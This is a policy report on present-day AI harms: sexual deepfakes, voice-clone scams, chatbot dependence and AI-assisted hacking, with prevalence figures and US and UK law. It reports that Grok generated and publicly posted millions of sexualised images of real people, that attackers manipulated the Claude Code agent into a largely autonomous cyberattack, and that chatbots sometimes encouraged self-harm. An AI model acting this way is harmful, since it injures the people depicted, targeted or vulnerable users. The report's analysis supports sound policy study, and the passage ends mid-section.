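# Near-term AI harms as a policy priority: sexual deepfakes, scams, chatbot dependence and AI-assisted hacking

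## What present-day AI harms are and how they are counted

Present-day AI harms are injuries to identifiable people that are caused, wholly or partly, by AI systems already in use. They range from biased hiring software to self-driving car crashes. Four come up repeatedly in debates over AI policy: sexual deepfakes, fraud, emotional dependence on chatbots, and break-ins to computer systems. Governments have to decide whether to regulate these harms and how to weigh them against warnings that future AI could cause a catastrophe.

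A sexual deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered sexual image or video of a real person who did not consent. In September 2023, girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys from local schools were sharing fake nude pictures of them. The boys had put ordinary photographs through a nudify tool, an app, website or chatbot function that turns a normal photo of a person into a nude or sexual one. These tools rely on image generators, which are models trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures. In a common design, the model is trained to remove random noise from pictures. It can then start from noise alone, or from part of an existing photo, and produce an image that fits a request. A nudify tool keeps the face and generates an invented body.

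Fraudsters use synthetic speech as well as pictures. Voice-cloning software has learned from many speakers how pitch, accent and rhythm vary, so it can estimate those features from a recording of a particular person and read out any text in that person's voice. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that she had answered her phone and heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing, and that a man had then demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes such calls as "distress" scams. It also describes criminals using AI to write romance scripts and emails in the style of a company's chief executive.

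The programs that write such text are language models, which learn to predict the next fragment of a text and are then trained to answer requests and hold a conversation. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. Emotional dependence here means reliance on a chatbot for comfort that the user finds hard to reduce or that displaces other relationships. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, talked for months with characters on the service Character.AI before he died by suicide in February 2024, and his mother's lawsuit alleged that he had become dependent on them.

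A language model with access to software can act as an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps. The model receives a goal and writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, to target large financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first documented large-scale cyberattack to run with minimal human intervention.

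Deepfakes, scams and hacking are all misuse, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines as people intentionally deploying AI to cause harm. Chatbot dependence is different because the product may work as its makers intended, the user may have sought it out, and there may be no attacker to report. This makes dependence harder to regulate and to count.

### The 2023 dispute

Grey and Segerie also sort AI risks by severity. Individual and local harms stay contained, even when they affect hundreds of thousands of people. Catastrophic risks would affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, but recovery would be possible. Existential risks would end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects.

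In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter calling for a temporary pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement for experts and public figures to sign. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and grouped that risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

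The replies were quick and often angry. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects several of them. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wanted time and attention to go to privacy, bias, and environmental and social impacts, because these problems were already happening. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, objected that talk of extinction implied that other harms were absent or unimportant, and pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, called existential risk a "fantasy" and said the statement interfered with regulation and was really aimed at the European Union's coming AI Act. An editorial in *Nature* also raised the concern that immediate problems would be overlooked. Sexual deepfakes and scams were not prominent in these replies, but the same argument applies to them.

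Part of the dispute was about which research should be called "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) document how researchers and organisations often defined the term as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which left work on bias, misinformation and privacy at the margin. They propose broadening the definition to include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that the label matters in practice because a field's boundaries influence which projects get priority and which experts policymakers hear.

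People in this dispute often conflate two claims. The sufficiency claim is that present-day harms justify certain rules even if existential risk is zero. The priority claim is that present-day harms should get attention and resources before catastrophic risks. Riedl's remark about limited funding applies only to the priority claim, since a law against sexual deepfakes could be worth having however governments divide their research money. Both claims depend on how large the harms are and how much of them AI causes, and the published figures measure quite different things.

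### Four kinds of figure

The easiest figures to find are counts of reported cases: complaints to the police, lawsuits, notices to child-protection bodies and entries in incident databases. These miss victims who don't report, who may be nearly all victims of consumer fraud. Mengesha and colleagues cite research which found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private US organisation that handles consumer complaints. They sketch a correction for investment scams that multiplies complaints by 20. This correction is uncertain because the underlying surveys date from 2005 to 2017, before cheap voice clones, and because someone who has lost their savings may well be more likely to complain than someone who has lost $40. The number of accounts a company bans, or of child-safety reports it files, also reflects how much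 it spends on looking, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI.

Survey prevalence is the share of a sample who say something has happened to them. It includes people who never complained to anyone, so it is the better guide to private or embarrassing harms. It still misses victims who don't know they are victims, such as a woman whose deepfake circulates in a group chat she has never seen. When a harm is rare, a few wrong answers can also distort the rate. If ten of 1,000 respondents say they have been the subject of a sexual deepfake, but five of them misread the question, the published rate is double the true one. It is also hard to tell from a survey whether AI made any difference, unless the questions are very carefully worded.

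Another kind of count covers cases that mention AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when the information in it contains a reference to artificial intelligence, and 22,364 complaints met that test in 2025. This loose test can both overcount and undercount AI use. A complaint about a bogus investment in an AI start-up would seem to qualify even if the fraudster used no AI, while a complaint from a victim who never suspected that the voice was synthetic would not. The FBI takes the gap between investment losses with a reported AI link and all investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be right, but there would be the same gap if most of the fraudsters had used no AI. The label does not yet show a trend because the FBI did not record it in 2023 or 2024.

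Policymakers would most like to know the added harm, which is the harm observed minus the harm that would have occurred without AI. If a fraudster clones a grandson's voice but would otherwise have imitated the grandson himself and taken the same sum from the same pensioner, the added harm is zero, even though the complaint would correctly mention AI. If a schoolboy who can't edit photographs makes a deepfake in a minute and would never have made one by hand, all of the harm is added. Added harm can also be negative. Mengesha and colleagues make this point about self-driving cars, whose crashes have to be compared with those that human drivers would have had on the same roads.

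Added harm is hard to measure because nobody can observe the world without AI. Someone has to estimate what would have happened, and that estimate can largely determine the result. The figure also doesn't measure the injury itself, since the pensioner in the example has lost the same amount of money whatever the added harm is.

### Attempts, success and loss

For harms that involve an attacker, a simple product makes the estimate easier to inspect:

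harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Take an invented gang of telephone scammers, first without AI and then with software that writes the scripts and does the talking.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 0.8% |
| Victims | 10 | 40 |
| Loss per victim | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total loss | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The added harm is $150,000, even though each call is less likely to succeed. The success rate could fall as low as 0.2% before the gang's takings returned to their old level. Evidence that people see through AI scams more often than human ones therefore does not, on its own, show that AI scams do less damage. Measuring the damage also requires the number of calls, which is usually unknown.

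Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply a more detailed version of this product to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one launches in a year. They estimate every factor for a baseline with little or no AI, then again for attackers who use AI. They call an increase in the number of attacks "volume uplift", an increase in the chance of success "efficacy uplift", and the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims "target uplift". Because the factors multiply, they compare contributions by taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In the telephone example, the fivefold increase in calls contributes 1.61 and the lower success rate contributes −0.22. The total of 1.39 is the natural logarithm of four, the factor by which losses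 grew.

One of their scenarios, a data breach by fairly unskilled attackers, behaves much like the invented gang. AI doesn't improve the success rate, but it brings one of the largest increases in volume, so expected harm rises. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, and language models simulating experts estimated it for the other eight. The risk models also don't account for defenders improving their defences in response. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For now, the method is more useful than the numbers because it lets critics identify which factor is wrong.

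Chatbot dependence does not fit the formula, because nobody is attempting to cause harm. The nearest equivalent is exposure multiplied by harm per exposure. Mengesha and colleagues applied this to conversations in which US users raised suicide or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew about 1.7-fold. Total harm on this measure therefore rose, although the average conversation became safer. The estimate relies heavily on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other chatbot, and it does not measure what the users would have done without a chatbot.

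### What incident databases record

Many claims about the growth of AI harm rest on incident databases, mainly the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles for human editors to review. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them.

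An event must pass six filters before either database lists it. Someone must notice the harm and recognise that AI played a part. A record must survive and reach someone willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge that it fits the definition of an incident. If half the cases that reached each filter passed it, about one case in 64 would be listed. DeStefano's call became widely known because she spoke about it in public. A similar call to someone who hung up and told nobody would have been filtered out early.

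Some harms are more likely to be counted than others. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the press favours surprising and controversial stories, and that the AI Incident Database takes its reports almost exclusively from English-language media. Large, English-speaking AI companies are over-represented for the same reason, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents. Harms that build up slowly are the most likely to be missed. The databases used in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) define an incident as a single event, which is a poor fit for a gradually growing reliance on a chatbot. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, says its method probably under-counts some harms, including the formation of dependency.

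Even the incidents that are recorded are hard to count. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database gave them 12 matches for the same year, but two of those described broad patterns that together might represent about 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm. A rise in recorded incidents can therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI, or more news coverage. The number can also level off as AI becomes routine and single incidents stop being news. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data instead of incident counts for harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or private, such as conversations about suicide.

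## How sexual deepfakes are made and spread, and whom they hurt

Sexual deepfakes began as a hobby for people with some technical skill. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of female celebrities. The face-swapping software of the time was hard to use and its results were uneven. By 2025 a teenager with a phone and a classmate's photograph could get a fake nude within minutes, without knowing anything about the software.

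Many companies play a part in making and spreading sexual deepfakes, and most of them don't sell anything sexual. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) used more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies involved into 11 categories with five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; the apps, websites and chatbots through which people use the models |
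| Distribution | Social media, private chats and dedicated websites |
| Discovery | Deepfake forums; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Sites where developers share code and models; hosting, domain and sign-in services |
| Monetisation | Payment processors |

### From a photograph to a fake nude

The images a model is trained on limit what it can produce. One undressing app from 2019 could produce only female nudes, because its training pictures showed no men. Pornography has turned up in several large general-purpose image collections, and some of these also contained intimate pictures posted without consent or known child abuse images. A model trained on such a collection may be able to produce sexual images even if its developer never intended it to.

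A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests and ban users. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone can then download the model, remove the filters and train it further on a narrower set of pictures. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 deepfake model variants on model-sharing sites, most of them sexual and most depicting women. When one of these sites banned models of real people in April 2025, users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site.

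Most people who make sexual deepfakes use a nudify tool rather than running a model themselves. The tools' operators say they use generative AI but don't say which model, which makes it hard to hold the model's developer responsible. General-purpose chatbots can do some of this too. WIRED journalists found people using ChatGPT and Gemini to turn photos of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis.

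Some people learn to make sexual deepfakes from volunteers on online forums. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments on the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit, all from June to November 2025. The 4chan users were mostly hobbyists who swapped models and advice. They shared 156 small add-on files that adapt a model to a particular person, and these targeted 141 female celebrities. Reddit had more advertising, with links to 54 commercial nudify tools. Some newcomers became creators, and Medeiros and colleagues linked 56.3% of these cases to "educators", users who post guides and answer questions. It is hard to say how many of those newcomers would have managed alone, especially as only about 4% of the 4chan comments came from people who posted under a name and could be followed over time.

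*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a 4chan board where some people request sexual deepfakes and others make them. When only a few skilled producers could make convincing fakes, they mainly targeted female celebrities. Now that making them takes little effort, the targets include people whom only the requester knows.

### How people find the tools and the images

Sexual deepfakes circulate in group chats, on social media and on websites devoted to them. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found tens of thousands of sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women, across eleven such websites.

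Search engines make these sites easy to reach. According to Ding and colleagues, the independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran Google searches on 100 public figures, including politicians, singers and chess players. When she combined a name with a common word for AI fakes, the first page of results included a deepfake pornography site 99.69% of the time. Anyone who types such a query is already looking for deepfakes, so this is weak evidence of how many people come across them by accident.

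Makers of nudify tools also advertise, and some reward customers who bring in others. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, tracked 34 of these tools and counted more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could show women naked or in very little clothing. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. Image-editing apps can have other uses, so the download figure does not show how many people used them to undress someone. Both companies removed dozens of apps after press coverage.

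The tools rely on ordinary internet businesses. The Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited 85 nudify websites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Google's sign-in service worked on 53. Some sellers display the logos of major payment companies, and in 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states asked those companies to stop serving those sellers.

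A supplier can badly disrupt a deepfake site by withdrawing. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, had more than 650,000 users when it closed in early May 2025. Its operators said that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service. About a week earlier, it had become almost certain that a federal law against such images would pass. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the two events together in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. On three other forums, they compared activity in the sections for sexual deepfakes with a statistical mix of the sections for other pornography, which they used to estimate what would have happened without the two events. They concluded that such events may change where and when people make and share the images without reducing the total.

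### Grok

In the winter of 2025–26 one company, Elon Musk's xAI, supplied several parts of this chain. It makes the chatbot Grok, which is built into X, the social network Musk also owns. On 29 December X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users asked Grok to take off a woman's clothes, put her in a bikini or place her in a sexual position. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically did not produce full nudity but did produce pictures of people in revealing clothes. Grok posted the images in the public comments on X, so users did not have to find somewhere to share them.

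Three estimates of the scale soon appeared. An analysis reported by Bloomberg found as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 41% of the roughly 4.4 million images it posted in that time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, put the total number of sexualised images at about three million over 11 days.

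A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows how the CCDH made its estimate. The group took a sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made and used AI to help classify them. It judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualised and applied that share to the whole. With a random sample of that size, chance alone would move the estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. Classification mistakes or a different definition of "sexualised" could move it much further.

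The estimates are closer than they look in the headlines, because the CCDH counted men, women and children, whereas the Times counted only women and covered a slightly shorter period. The CCDH's figure for women alone was just under two million.

Its estimate for children is less certain. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts it at 23,000, or about 0.5% of all the images. That is based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number about a fifth higher or lower, and the difficulty of judging someone's age from a picture adds to the uncertainty. All of these figures are counts of images, and one woman could appear in dozens of them. They also don't show how many images were sexual deepfakes in the strict sense, since some may have depicted invented people or users who had uploaded their own photos.

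On 9 January 2026, X restricted the feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that people who had not paid could still alter images elsewhere on X, on Grok's website and in its mobile app. On 14 January, X added technical restrictions on undressing people. It ultimately imposed a worldwide block on edits that show real people in revealing clothing, and blocked newly generated images of that kind where they are illegal. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still be used to undress people after 14 January. The episode prompted investigations in several countries, and in April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

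### How many people it happens to

The best evidence on adults comes from a survey that the polling company YouGov carried out in May and June 2023. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Of 16,693 adults in Australia, Mexico, South Korea, the United States and six European countries, 2.2% said someone had made a pornographic deepfake of them, shared one or threatened to share one since they turned 18. The rate for making one was 1.2%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2.2% as the share who said someone had generated such images of them, but that figure also includes sharing and threats to share.

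The survey probably missed most of what nudify tools produce, because it didn't ask whether still pictures were deepfakes. Respondents who reported a digitally altered sexual image were asked that question only if they said the image was a video. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), a second paper on the same survey, reports that 8.0% of respondents said someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. Some of those pictures must have been made with AI and others with ordinary photo editing. Based on these answers, between 1.2% and 8.0% of adults in 2023 knew of an AI-made sexual image of themselves.

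Figures for teenagers are more recent. Thorn, a US child-protection non-profit, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About one in 17 said they had been the victim of a deepfake nude, and about one in eight knew someone who had.

UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in one year. UNICEF and its partners interviewed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, in nationally representative household surveys. They then scaled up the national rates using population figures and estimates of how many children go online. The highest national rates were about one child in 25, or roughly 40 of the 1,000 interviewed. The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social media* reports a later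 figure from the same project of 1.1 million children in nine countries.

Child-protection bodies count the images themselves, or reports about them. UNICEF treats any sexualised image of a child made with AI as child sexual abuse material, whether or not it shows an identifiable child. It argues that even images of invented children feed demand and make it harder for police to tell which victims are real. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Slightly better searching could not explain such a large increase, but the count covers only videos that analysts found and doesn't show how many children were harmed.

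In the United States, technology companies report suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). It received more than 30,000 reports in 2025 about users who had tried to generate such material, according to Medeiros and colleagues. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in total, mainly because Amazon had found suspected abuse images, not made by AI, in data collected for training AI models.

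It is tempting to add these numbers up, but they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Where and when | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Adults reporting a deepfake video of themselves, made, shared or threatened | Ten countries, since age 18, asked in 2023 | 2.2% |
| Thorn | Young people reporting a deepfake nude of themselves | United States, ages 13–20, asked in 2024 | About 6% |
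| UNICEF | Children reporting a sexual deepfake in the past year | 11 countries, ages 12–17 | 1.2 million |
| NCMEC | Reports of attempts to generate abuse images of children | 2025 | Over 30,000 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | AI-made abuse videos found by analysts | 2025 | 3,440 |
| CCDH | Sexualised images, with or without consent | X, 11 days | About 3 million |

Suppose a boy makes 30 fake nudes of one classmate. A survey would count one victim, if she knew about the pictures and was willing to say so. The company behind the tool might file one report, several or none. A hotline that found the pictures could count 30. Adding the three numbers could give a total of 32 cases, even though only one girl was harmed.

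### Who makes them, and of whom

Studies of the images and surveys of people differ considerably on who the victims are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the images as overwhelmingly targeting women and girls, and the evidence from forums and websites supports that. But in the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said someone had made a deepfake video of them. Men were also about twice as likely to report a threat to share one.

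Both could be true. A famous woman may appear in thousands of pictures and still count as one person, and surveys miss women who don't know that fakes of them exist. Men may be more likely to learn of a fake because someone is using it to blackmail them. With rates this low, joke answers and misunderstandings could also account for part of the gap. The survey is good evidence that men are victims too, but not that they are the main victims.

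People who make sexual deepfakes often know the victim. Across all kinds of image abuse in the survey, including real photos shared without consent, almost half of the victims said a current or former partner was responsible. About 57% said the person responsible was a man, and 31% said a woman. Only 1.0% of respondents admitted making a deepfake video, though people who have made one have a reason not to admit it.

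At schools, the maker is often a classmate, as in Almendralejo. Nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported cases since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims, according to Medeiros and colleagues. More than 60 of the alleged victims came from one North American case. These figures can only be a small part of the total. In 2024, South Korean news organisations exposed networks of Telegram chat rooms in which people made and exchanged sexual images of women and girls. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting that found victims, including pupils and teachers, at more than 500 schools in South Korea alone. Chat room members often came from the same school or institution as their victims and collected the photographs together.

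### What happens to victims

No large study has followed the victims of sexual deepfakes over time, so most of the evidence on their distress comes from research on image abuse in general. In the ten-country survey, 61.4% of those who had experienced any such abuse reported at least one harm from their most serious experience. A third said it had damaged their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to say so, and 1.55 times as likely to report damage to an intimate relationship.

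Respondents could describe other effects in their own words, and about three-quarters of the 274 answers that Umbach and colleagues coded described no impact. Some of these people explained that nobody else had seen the picture. This suggests that the harm depends greatly on distribution, although victims can't always know whether a picture has been shared.

People who know an image is fake may still punish the person in it. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women. One of them, a 23-year-old student whom the paper calls Riya, was active in several student organisations when some of her peers spread sexual images with her face on them. The images reached her friends and relatives. She came under pressure to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to quit her studies and leave campus. Riya did not go to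 the police because she thought they would not find the culprits and feared a complaint would attract the press.

The fifteen interviews show how a fake picture can drive someone out of public life, though not how often this happens, and the damage to a woman's reputation is probably greater in Bangladesh than in many other places. Other interviewees described restricting who could see their photos, and Ding and colleagues report that some schools in Australia and South Korea have let pupils remove their pictures from the yearbook. These precautions are a loss to the people who take them, even if nobody ever makes a deepfake of them.

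Sexual deepfakes are also used for extortion. In sextortion, someone threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim pays or does something else, such as sending more images. Until recently, the offender usually had to obtain a real picture first, often by posing as a romantic interest and persuading the victim to send one. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) points out that an offender can now make a fake from a public photo instead. People who have never sent anyone an intimate picture can therefore face the same threat.

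That makes more people possible targets, but it doesn't show how many receive threats. In the 2023 survey, 14.5% of adults said someone had threatened to share a sexual image of them, and 1.2% reported a threat involving a deepfake video. So at most about one in twelve of those threatened had faced a threat involving a deepfake video. The share is probably higher if still images are included, and nudify tools have spread since the survey.

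UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) reports that child victims of online sexual abuse were four times as likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This figure covers abuse ranging from unwanted sexual messages to extortion, so it does not measure the effect of deepfakes specifically. The association may also arise partly because children who are already distressed are easier for abusers to reach. Victims told no one in more than 40% of cases, and fewer than 1% of cases were reported to authorities such as the police, social workers or helplines.

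### How much of the harm AI adds

Image abuse was already common before nudify tools spread. In the 2023 survey, 22.6% of adults had experienced at least one form of it, including secret filming, stolen pictures and threats, about ten times the share who reported a deepfake video. South Korea had already been through a wave of secret filming in public places, followed by the "Nth room" case of 2019, in which members of Telegram chat rooms extorted sexual images from women and girls. Cha and colleagues argue that each new technology gave the same misogyny another outlet. If they are right, some of the men in the 2024 chat rooms would have abused women even without deepfakes.

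AI nevertheless removes obstacles that used to stop people. Someone who wants a sexual picture of a colleague no longer has to be her partner, break into her phone, hide a camera or learn photo editing. AI probably adds the most harm when the perpetrator is a classmate, colleague or stranger, who usually has only ordinary photos of the victim. It may add little harm when an abusive former partner already has real sexual pictures.

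Nobody has measured the size of this change. Doing so would require asking similar people the same question before and after the tools became common, which the surveys were not designed to do. UNICEF's project surveyed 12 countries in 2020 and 2021 without asking about AI-made images, then asked about them in different countries in 2024 and 2025. The ten-country survey has the earlier measurement for adults, but its question about deepfakes excluded still images.

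AI may also add harm by making offenders harder to catch. Wyss and colleagues compare a secretly filmed video with a deepfake made from a woman's public photos. The video can contain a recognisable bedroom, a tattoo or location data, and only a few people could have recorded it, whereas almost anyone could have made the deepfake. They base this argument on constructed scenarios, not police records. They also note that nudify tools leave evidence, such as payment records, uploaded photos and copies on the maker's phone, but investigators usually need a suspect before they can obtain it.

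## Laws against sexual deepfakes

Most laws against sexual deepfakes punish the person who made or shared the picture, so they work only if someone can identify that person. Some newer laws place duties on companies, which are usually easier to find. Lawmakers have intervened at five points.

| Point of intervention | Main example | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Making the image | UK offence of creating or requesting one | In force since February 2026 |
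| Sharing it | US Take It Down Act, criminal part | In force since May 2025 |
| Hosting it | US Take It Down Act, removal duty | In force since May 2026 |
| Supplying the tool | Minnesota and UK bans on nudify tools | Minnesota's on hold since October 2026; UK's became law in April 2026 |
| Compensating the victim | US DEFIANCE Act | Senate passed it in January 2026; House has not voted |

Nearly every US state has a law on sexual deepfakes. Ding and colleagues read 63 of these laws, from 44 states, and found that only five (7.9%) explicitly target technology companies. California requires social media platforms to give users a way to report sexual deepfakes. New York lets victims ask a court to order websites to remove images permanently. Tennessee forbids tools designed to produce unlawful images. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes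 if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Texas makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake but exempts providers of publicly available AI software.

Small differences in a law's wording can decide which companies are liable. A nudify app that nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. The reverse could be true of a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't designed to undress people in images but that some users use that way.

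None of the five laws explicitly covers training datasets, deepfake forums, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, model-sharing sites, hosting services or payment companies. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo because searches such as "undress apps" led straight to the tools without warning. They urged the companies to block such results, but the companies face no penalty for ignoring the letter.

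### Making and sharing

In the UK, it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to make a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, even if the maker never shows it to anyone. Asking someone else to make one is also a crime. Parliament had approved the offence in June 2025, but ministers had not brought it into force. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a law firm's briefing, they finally did so because of the Grok episode.

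The US Congress took a narrower approach in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which does not punish making an image. The crime is to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" online. The Act defines this as an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

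- the person did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the picture is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publisher intended harm, or publication caused psychological, financial or reputational harm.

If the person is under 18, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Publishing a deepfake carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a child. The Act has parallel offences for real intimate pictures and leaves the separate laws on child sexual abuse images in place.

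These definitions exclude some harmful pictures. A crude fake may not qualify, even if it humiliates the person it shows. The Act also uses a 2022 law's definition of an intimate picture, which broadly requires nudity or explicit sexual conduct. Many of the pictures Grok made of women in bikinis would therefore fall outside it.

### The 48-hour removal rule

The second part of the Act gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. The requirement applies to public websites and apps that mainly host material posted by their users, and to sites that routinely publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

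If a student finds a fake nude of herself on a forum, she or someone acting for her can send the forum a signed written request to remove it. The request must include enough information to locate the picture, a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and contact details. The forum then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. If it doesn't, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC can seek a civil penalty, but the removal rule gives her no right to sue the forum herself.

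The rule applies only once somebody sends a request, so it can't help victims who don't know that a picture exists. If a classmate generates a second picture from the same photo of a student, the new picture is not an identical copy, so the student has to send another request.

On the day enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make them. It also warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because their platforms gave victims no way to request the removal of images. A company could apparently resolve that complaint by adding a request form, and go on making fake nudes. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for victims. Each violation can cost a company up to $53,088, but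 the FTC does not appear to have sued or fined a platform under the Act so far.

UK ministers have pursued a similar duty. Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records a government clause that would require platforms to run "proportionate systems and processes" to take down intimate images that people report.

### False requests and over-removal

Critics of the 48-hour rule worry that platforms will remove lawful material. A platform that can't tell whether a request is genuine risks a penalty if it wrongly leaves the picture up, while the Act shields it from any claim over removing a lawful picture in good faith. The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes that this encourages "a somewhat aggressive approach" to removing content.

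Someone could exploit this by reporting a political opponent's satire or videos that a performer had consented to. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and no procedure for the person who posted the picture to contest its removal. US copyright law, which also relies on removal requests, has both. The Act's exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal rule. A newsworthy picture would usually be exempt from removal on a newspaper's website, because the newspaper's staff choose what it publishes, but not on social media.

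Congress included some safeguards against abusive removal requests. A request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good faith, and the rule covers only intimate pictures. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson defends the law as giving people, especially children, "recourse against digital exploitation and extortion". The case for a short deadline is that people can copy a picture for as long as it stays up, while a platform can restore a lawful picture later.

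That is a good argument for acting quickly, but not for denying the poster any way to object afterwards. Congress could add an appeal without lengthening the deadline. It could also require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how quickly they act and how many removals turn out to be mistaken. The Act doesn't require these figures, which makes it harder to know whether over-removal is common.

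### Bans on nudify tools

The removal rule covers pictures that someone has already posted, while a ban on the tools is meant to stop people from making such pictures.

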